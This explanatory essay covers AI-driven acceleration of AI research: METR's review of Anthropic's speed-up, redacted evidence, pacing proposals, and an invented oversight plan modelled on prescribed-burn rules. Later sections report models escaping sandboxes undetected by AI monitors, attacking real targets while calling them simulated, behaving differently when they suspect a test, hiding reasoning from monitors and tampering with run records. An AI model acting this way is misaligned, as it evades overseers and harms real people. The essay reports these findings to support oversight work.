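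METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
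| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The policy's threshold of 2 is well inside all three ranges, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

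METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train models) did not explain the acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

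Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress could be slower on work that is harder to score, such as choosing what to study.

### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Anthropic's example lets us calculate how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power still only triples in a year, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain needed for an 81-fold increase. That equals three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

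Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a similar estimate, two to three times the usual algorithmic progress, and works back to the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In her simple model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments:

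pace ∝ √(labor × computing power)

Without extra computing power, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She argues that if AI's help keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra acknowledges that the figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. But across a wide range of assumptions, doubling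 overall progress through AI takes much more than doubling what each researcher can do.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers."

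That is a real concern, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But the redactions cover the evidence that matters most for the threshold. Cotra says they include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and Zinner reports that they also include forecasts for future models. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot redo METR's estimate of 80 percent in the way they can redo the humidity calculation for the Las Dispensas burn from the temperatures its reviewers published. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

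### The August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's risk report, published in August, stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

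METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only "less than two" could have assumed that the speed-up was still well below the policy's threshold of two.

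METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. It also thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

### Meeting the threshold on expectation

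Anthropic's position changed quickly in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared the three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

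Anthropic based the final determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. The filing does not name the future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration.

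This also makes it unclear which of the policy's rules now apply. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, Anthropic could have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this rule. METR reviewed the August report before any such review was required.

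### What followed

Anthropic wrote in the November 10 filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. There is no public record of Anthropic introducing a new safeguard or a delay because it had met the threshold. Its existing plans continue, and it may have taken steps it has not disclosed.

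Two weeks after the filing, Anthropic still described slowing down as a possibility. It was responding to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to Mills, many employees at both companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

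OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree.

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, and it applies especially to automated research. An unreleased model can still help build its successor, so withholding a model protects the public from misuse but does not stop the research loop. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe.

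Anthropic also has a business reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core plan was to close the research loop, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if other companies did not, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

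### What an industry-wide limit could measure

Companies need a common way to measure their progress if they are to slow down together. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI systems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and assessed the proposal.

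Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the loss as a more intuitive number. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. A better model has lower loss and perplexity, but companies can compare their results only if they test on the same text in the same way.

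Training compute is a more familiar measure, but it misses improvements in algorithms, which Kaplan writes have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If a company kept every training run below a fixed compute limit while its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in the policy's example, its models after two years would be as good as models trained with the old algorithms and nine times as much compute. If AI mostly speeds up research on algorithms, a compute limit would miss much of the acceleration it was supposed to control.

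Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan thinks it is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one had since become far better at running experiments. For this reason, Kaplan also looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index on which AECI is based. This index can reflect gains from later training, but companies can tune their models to benchmarks. A limit based on both measures would be harder to get around than one based on either alone.

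Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting a company's total research compute could slow its progress even if the size of a single training run reveals little. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel research to avoid the limit. Such a limit would also address the shift at OpenAI in August, when researchers who had to use less of one model moved most of the work to other models.

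These proposals depend on companies sharing information that could help their rivals. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged this drawback when he published OpenAI's figures but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. A month before Kaplan published the loss curve, Anthropic had given the same concern as its reason for redacting METR's evidence. The curve is a useful disclosure, but it does not replace the evidence about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

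### An early trigger or a missing stop

The threshold arguably worked as an early warning. Anthropic declared it met when, by Anthropic's own assessment, its newest released model still fell short. METR's estimates were uncertain enough that a company could have used them as an excuse to wait. Including expectations in the policy therefore seems to have made a difference.

The announcement may still have been late. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thought plausible, the announcement came almost four months later. At double speed, nearly eight months of ordinary progress would have happened in that time.

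The consequences attached to Anthropic's threshold are harder to defend. A management action point on a prescribed burn is tied to a stated action, but the only new action Anthropic announced was to evaluate the implications. Anthropic broke no promise by continuing, because its policy never required it to stop at this point, and it is not obvious that it should have. OpenAI's policy requires a halt at its Critical threshold, but the late sign of that threshold is a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's trigger comes much earlier, so its policy can reasonably require less.

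The larger gap is that Anthropic's policy has no later threshold for AI research at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. If progress became four or eight times as fast as the baseline, Anthropic would have the same plans and the same two conditional promises to delay. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but the policy does not specify how much oversight is enough or what loss of oversight would require Anthropic to halt.

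Anthropic's next regular risk report is due by February 2027. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in that report whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where that matters, whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

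## The burn rules applied to one step of AI research automation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies set thresholds for what a model can do or how fast research is moving. A burn plan covers only particular fires on particular ground. A laboratory could write a similarly narrow plan for a single step in automating its research.

In this invented example, a laboratory's AI agents already run experiments that researchers choose, and the laboratory now wants the agents to choose the experiments too. The agents make 80 changes a day to the software and data that will produce the laboratory's next model, and its reviewers can check 200 a day. The parallels between the laboratory's plan and the escaped burns are inferences.

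This step is hard to hand over because nobody can quickly tell a well-chosen experiment from a poor one. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI systems in one of METR's tests, and METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful. Yet the newest models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work in a year. Agents may soon seem good enough to choose experiments before anyone can reliably confirm that they are.

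The laboratory's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the laboratory writes |
|---|---|
| Limits | At most 200 changes a day, with serious faults in at most 2 percent of those that reviewers check |
| Authorizer | A named official outside the research team, who can refuse |
| Expiry | Two months after the authorizer signs |
| Checklist | Six questions that the project lead answers and signs each day |
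| Pilot | Two weeks on one project, with small models and no internet access |
| Reserves | Ten more reviewers within a day, and researchers who can take back the choice of experiments |
| Action point | At 140 changes a day, start training more reviewers and add no new projects |
| Loss of control | Halt if reviewers can't clear a backlog within two days, or if an agent acts outside the project and nobody can establish within a day what it changed |

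### Limits that someone can measure

The plan behind the Calf Canyon fire required continuous snow but set no minimum depth, so thin snow could satisfy it. A laboratory's promise of "adequate human oversight" would have the same problem, because it also sets no minimum. Anyone can check a numerical requirement, such as 200 changes, by counting.

Even a numerical limit needs a rule about who calculates the number and from what data. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace fell on both sides of the policy's threshold. Cotra read the same assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared it met four days later.

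If agents combined every ten changes into one, the count would fall from 200 to 20 and the laboratory could meet its limit, but the reviewers would have just as much to read. An engineer might bundle changes without bad intent, simply to keep the records tidy. Limiting the reviewers' hours as well as the count would help.

The limit on faults is less reliable when reviewers are overloaded, because they miss more faults and the measured rate can fall while the real one rises. The laboratory can test for this by planting known faults among the changes. But even if the reviewers catch all 50 planted faults, they could still be missing as many as 6 percent of similar ones, and real faults may be harder to spot.

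### Why the approval has to expire

Suppose the number of changes that the agents make doubles every four months. That is about how fast METR originally found the length of tasks that models can complete to be growing, according to Newsroom America, though longer tasks don't necessarily mean more changes. After *t* months, the agents make

80 × 2^(*t*/4) changes a day,

which reaches the reviewers' limit of 200 when

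*t* = 4 × log₂(200/80) ≈ 5.3 months.

If the approval lasted a year, the agents would be making 640 changes a day by the end. The reviewers could check fewer than a third of these, and about 36,000 unchecked changes would have accumulated. The authorizer's decision would have been reasonable when it was made but wrong by the sixth month, even though no one had decided to reduce the checking.

The answer of 5.3 months is sensitive to the assumptions:

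| Assumption changed | Months until the agents outpace the reviewers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| The laboratory has twice as many reviewers | 9.3 |
| The agents' output doubles every two months | 2.6 |
| Each check takes twice as long | 1.3 |

Doubling the review team gains only four months. Letting agents choose experiments is meant to speed up the research, so a growth rate from before the handover is probably too low. Checking will probably slow down too, because reviewers knew what each change was for when a researcher chose the experiment, and now they also have to judge whether the experiment was worth running. The planner at Las Dispensas made a similar mistake by sizing the crew for the front of the fire and forgetting its sides.

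In every row except the last, a two-month approval ends before the agents outpace the reviewers. The laboratory therefore needs to measure the time per check during the pilot, before relying on the figure of 200.

It also has to act before it reaches the limit of 200 changes a day. If output doubles every four months and finding and training reviewers takes two months, that work must begin when the agents are making 200 / 2^(2/4), or about 141, changes a day, so the plan has an action point at 140. If output turned out to double every two months, the same lead time would require an action point of 100.

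An expiry date is useful even with a limit on the number of changes, because the limit covers only the changes someone counts. At Las Dispensas, contractors left piles of debris after the plan was first approved, and none of the instruments listed in the prescription measured them. An expiry date gives someone a reason to look again even if every reading is normal.

The ranger there formally reviewed the plan again but approved it with the same outdated description of the fuel. The laboratory's authorizer could make the same mistake by signing the old form with a new date. To prevent this, the authorizer could pick 50 recent changes at random before each renewal and have someone outside the team check them from scratch. A new model, a new tool or wider access should end the approval immediately, even if it has not yet expired.

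### The daily checklist

The project lead answers these questions every morning, and any "no" stops the agents:

1. Is this the model that the authorizer approved, with the same tools and access?
2. Were yesterday's figures within every limit, according to records that the agents cannot edit?
3. Are enough reviewers working today to check the expected number of changes?
4. Did the reviewers catch the faults that a colleague planted this week?
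5. Has someone cut off the agents' access this week and confirmed that their jobs stopped?
6. Has the project lead asked everyone on the team for objections and answered each one in writing?

The answers have to be in writing because the team at Cerro Grande only discussed its checklist, so it may have missed a misunderstanding about backup crews. The last question is there because some staff at Las Dispensas had doubts, and no one recorded whether the burn boss heard them.

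The easiest way to defeat the checklist would be to have an agent draft the answers from a dashboard and the project lead sign them. The fifth question is the best protection against this because somebody has to do something to answer it, and many organizations have a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried.

Completing a checklist doesn't correct a bad plan. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers at Las Dispensas observed that training for burn staff concentrated on writing and carrying out plans that complied with policy. People who learn mainly to comply may be less likely to ask whether the plan matches the ground in front of them. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group points out that planning errors are often the easiest to fix because they are not urgent, and that they add to errors made on the day of the burn. A laboratory likewise has more time to fix errors in its plan before it starts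 the agents than after.

### The pilot as a test fire

The crew at Las Dispensas lit its test fire on a rocky knob with little fuel. An equivalent pilot would have the agents choose experiments on a well-studied problem, where published papers already indicate what to try. It would formally count as a pilot but show very little about the agents' judgment on an open question.

The pilot is also small. At 20 changes a day for two weeks, the agents make 280 changes, so a kind of fault that occurs once in 1,000 changes would have a 76 percent chance of not appearing. In the following two months, the agents would make about 5,800 changes, and the same fault would appear about six times.

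Two weeks may not be enough to tell whether the agents choose experiments well, either. Suppose 30 percent of the experiments researchers choose give a useful result, compared with 20 percent of those the agents choose. With 40 experiments each, the researchers would get 12 useful results on average and the agents 8. But if both were equally good, at 25 percent, the agents would still get at least four fewer useful results than the researchers about one time in five.

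Agents may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In tests by OpenAI, agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

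A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examined the model's internal workings and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. Without that estimate, the laboratory can't adjust its pilot results for the change.

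Suspecting a test can make agents more reckless, although the natural worry is that it makes them behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust.

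Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

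In burn terms, this was a test fire that escaped. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and the laboratory should keep its pilot offline for the same reason. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, just as a burn boss should take a bad test fire seriously.

Tests can also make agents look more capable than they are. Benchmarks are used to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with company data on real work and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from differences in how people define and grade the work. Still, a laboratory that relied on benchmarks could let its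 agents choose experiments well before they were ready.

A better pilot would use the real projects. For two weeks, the agents could propose experiments alongside the researchers, while a person still decided which ones to run. The work would be representative, and a bad proposal would do little harm. But the pilot would not show what happens when agents build on their own earlier choices, just as a small test fire cannot show how a mass ignition behaves. The laboratory would have to watch for that in the first weeks of the full handover.

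### Reserves that are free when needed

When the crew at Las Dispensas called for help, the contingency crews were at a training meeting in Taos. The laboratory could find its reserves unavailable too if it lists ten reviewers who are also the reserves for three other projects. That might work in an ordinary week, but all four projects could need the same ten people in the week before a product release, and a problem in software the projects share would affect them all at once.

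The researchers who used to choose the experiments are also reserves, but only while they remember how to choose them. After six months without making these decisions, they might need weeks to understand what the agents had been doing and why. Having them choose one experiment in ten would keep them in practice, though this would slow the work somewhat.

The laboratory might prefer to use AI as its reserve, since software is available at any hour. AISI reports that companies typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. To test how well this works, AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according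 to 凤凰网科技.

The 45 percent leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs, and it was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. So the laboratory should use AI monitors, but not as a substitute for the ten people. An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, particularly if both come from the same model.

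### Triggers with an action attached

The high-wind rule at Lower North Fork had an "and/or" that excused the crew from staying. The laboratory's action point leaves no such choice, so at 140 changes a day the laboratory must both start training reviewers and stop adding projects, even if the current reviewers are keeping up comfortably.

It could formally satisfy an action point by defining the action as something like "assess the situation", much as Anthropic evaluated the implications when it met its own threshold.

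Unlike a burn crew, a laboratory can enforce a limit automatically. Its software could block the agents' 201st change of the day until the authorizer intervenes. The agents must not be able to alter that software. This is a practical concern because, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, although METR found no evidence that they had altered their recorded reasoning.

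### Declaring a loss of control

The patrol leader at Lower North Fork declared an escape only when the fire had reached seven acres. Criteria fixed in advance can make it easier to declare early, because the person declaring is following the plan rather than admitting failure. The laboratory's plan should name someone other than the project lead to decide whether to declare a failure. It should let that person declare one when it is likely, as the rule for burns that leave their project area does.

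The criteria should concern what the agents did, not why. If the plan required proof that an agent had "deliberately" evaded its limits, the laboratory could argue about intent for weeks without declaring anything. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications make misbehavior harder to analyze. An agent that used a password without permission has met the criterion, whatever explanation appears in its reasoning. A rule that counted only incidents that caused damage outside the company would be just as easy to satisfy on paper, because the same action might do no damage nine times and a great deal the tenth.

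Stopping the agents does not undo their changes. If the laboratory halted them after two months, about 5,800 changes would remain in its software and training data, and rechecking them all at 200 a day would take 29 days. During that time, a bad change could affect the next model even with no agents running. The Calf Canyon fire similarly revived from piles that had looked burned out for months. The plan should bar the laboratory from training a new model on the agents' work until reviewers have rechecked that work.

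### What a burn window would be for AI

Several conditions at a laboratory vary from week to week, as the weather does for a burn boss, and the laboratory can forecast some of them:

| Condition | How well the laboratory could forecast it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers at work | Weeks ahead, from holidays and release dates |
| Arrival of a new model or tool | Weeks ahead, since the laboratory sets the date |
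| Number of changes a day | A few months ahead, if growth is steady |
| How easily people can monitor the next model | Poorly, until someone tests it |
| A security incident that takes staff away | Hardly at all |

A good window would be a quiet month with a full review team, a model the laboratory has used for some time, and no unresolved incident. These conditions are worth writing down because laboratories may be tempted to hand over more work just as a new model arrives, when they know least about it.

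Long-range forecasts are less reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the growth in the length of task that models can complete, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the same tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the length doubles every four months, a laboratory might know quite well how fast its agents were improving and still misjudge the date they would reach a given level by almost five months either way.

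How well people can monitor models has been even harder to predict. AISI measured how difficult a math problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong math competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could miss more as agents become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

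In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. In *Loss of Oversight*, they wrote that they expected its foundations to erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

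A crew that waits for another burn window has usually lost only time, because if April is too dry, October may be damp enough. But AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitoring will reverse by itself, so a laboratory that waits may find each window worse than the last. Fire managers face a milder form of this problem. After Las Dispensas, the chief of the U.S. Forest Service wrote that climate change was narrowing the windows in which crews can burn safely.

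This is a fairly weak reason to hurry while people can still follow most of what the agents do, because the laboratory will replace those agents with its next model, which may be harder to monitor. Hurrying would give it a few months of experience and leave it with a process that depends on agents. Better monitoring would do more to open a window, and the laboratory can work on that itself, while a burn boss has to wait for rain.

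### Whether a rival's progress belongs on the list

A rival's progress matters to the decision. If a less careful company is about to automate the same step, the laboratory may lose influence by waiting, and the public may be no safer. Burn planners face a comparable risk when they don't burn, and they should weigh it in the environmental analysis, long before the day of the burn.

But the comparison does not belong in the prescription. The prescription includes humidity because it changes how the fire behaves, while a rival's new model does not change how the laboratory's agents behave or how many changes its reviewers can check. If the comparison were on the daily list, people would mostly use it to justify accepting a bad reading on another item. Pressure to catch up may have had that effect at Las Dispensas.

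When it asks for approval, the laboratory could argue openly that its rivals make waiting dangerous. If the authorizer agreed that this danger justified a higher limit, the plan would state the new limit and the reason for it, and the laboratory would still have to stop at that limit.

Other companies' activity could count as a condition in one respect, as wildfires elsewhere do when they tie up the country's fire crews. If several AI companies automated the same step in the same month, they might compete for the few qualified outside evaluators. A laboratory tempted to hurry because its competitors were automating the step would then have a reason to make approval stricter.

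### Who may refuse ignition

The superintendent at Cerro Grande could refuse the burn but lacked the technical knowledge to judge the plan. The neighbors, who had more to lose, had no power to refuse it. Whoever authorizes the step at the laboratory therefore needs technical knowledge or independent advice, full access to the evidence, and the power to say no.

It would be easy to appoint an outsider who had only some of these. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in the future. Under the terms of this review, a reader has to trust that a harsher one would have appeared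 too. Anthropic later did redact much of METR's evidence on research speed. An authorizer can work with confidential evidence, as long as the laboratory can't withhold it from the authorizer.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before the U.S. Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

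The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to the agency administrator's signature. A company would need a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. But the administrator signs before the crew lights the burn, while the Act would require approval only at release. The invented laboratory wants to use its agents internally, where they could choose thousands of experiments and help build a successor before there was anything to release.

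The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, could reach further inside AI companies. It would place government evaluators there and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, Hashim and colleagues report. Of all the bills' provisions, this limit comes closest to addressing the laboratory's problem, in which the agents outgrow the reviewers. The sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

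Emergency authority is closer to a wildfire declaration than to an ignition authorization, because the work continues unless an official recognizes the danger in time and steps in. A crew can't light a prescribed burn until an agency administrator authorizes it, and the administrator can withhold authorization without proving that the burn is dangerous.

Government evaluators would be more independent than an agency administrator, who works for the organization that wants to burn and may have acreage targets to meet. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. For now, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor hired by the developer may see a great deal, but that alone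 would not give the auditor the power to refuse a step.

The strongest approval rule for the laboratory's step would combine parts of both bills. It would place evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, and require a signature before anything proceeds, as in the MONITOR Act. The signature requirement would cover internal use as well as release, and each approval would need an expiry date, as an ignition authorization has. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the laboratory began today and its agents' output kept doubling every four months, the agents would by then be making about 1,800 changes a day, nine times as many as its reviewers could check.

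## How AI research differs from fire

The invented laboratory's plan borrows rules that agencies developed for fire, and those rules may work poorly where AI research behaves differently. One basic difference is how the two grow.

If a fire spreads outward from one point at a steady speed through uniform fuel, its perimeter grows in proportion to time and its area in proportion to time squared. Each doubling of the area therefore takes about 41 percent longer than the last. A steady wind makes the fire oval instead of circular, but its area still grows in proportion to time squared. A rising wind or a steeper slope speeds the fire up, and spot fires can make it grow much faster once each one starts more than one other on average.

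The spot fire that escaped at Lower North Fork roughly fits the rule, though two measurements are a weak test. The fire grew from 1.5 acres at 1:50 p.m. to seven acres at 2:30. If its area grew with the square of time, it began at about 1:15, which agrees with the crew's account. If it had instead doubled every 18 minutes from the start, it would already have been ten feet across at about 11 a.m., before the wind rose.

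For AI research, Eth and Davidson use a number called *r*. It is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort ever spent on the software doubles. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, and research effort rises in step with software quality. Each doubling of quality then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but twice as much effort is available to do it. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

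2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

If the first doubling takes a month, small differences in *r* matter a great deal by the tenth, when the software is about 1,000 times better:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.41 times | 75 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
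| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 3.4 months |

The top row has the same growth law as the area of a fire in steady conditions. Above *r* = 1, AI research would keep accelerating, which a fire does only if something else changes. Even a loop that is slowing down could be hard to manage. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first year if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month.

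### Estimates of r

Estimates of *r* depend on how researchers measure progress and effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the growth in AI companies' staff, and looks mainly at the cost of running models rather than training them.

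| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, frontier AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson, best guess from past trends | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, allowing for fixed hardware | None given | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down. If it did speed up, the change could be fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, assuming full automation, no other bottlenecks and returns that stay at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

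Tadepalli thinks a single number is not enough, because the usual model treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. In Tadepalli's model, the loop accelerates only if AI both takes over new research tasks and becomes cheaper to run quickly enough. Otherwise, progress is limited either by people doing the tasks AI hasn't learned or by a fixed supply of computers that has to cover more and more work. Recent trends give a ratio of 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for cost, so cost is the more likely obstacle. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

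### The dispute over compute

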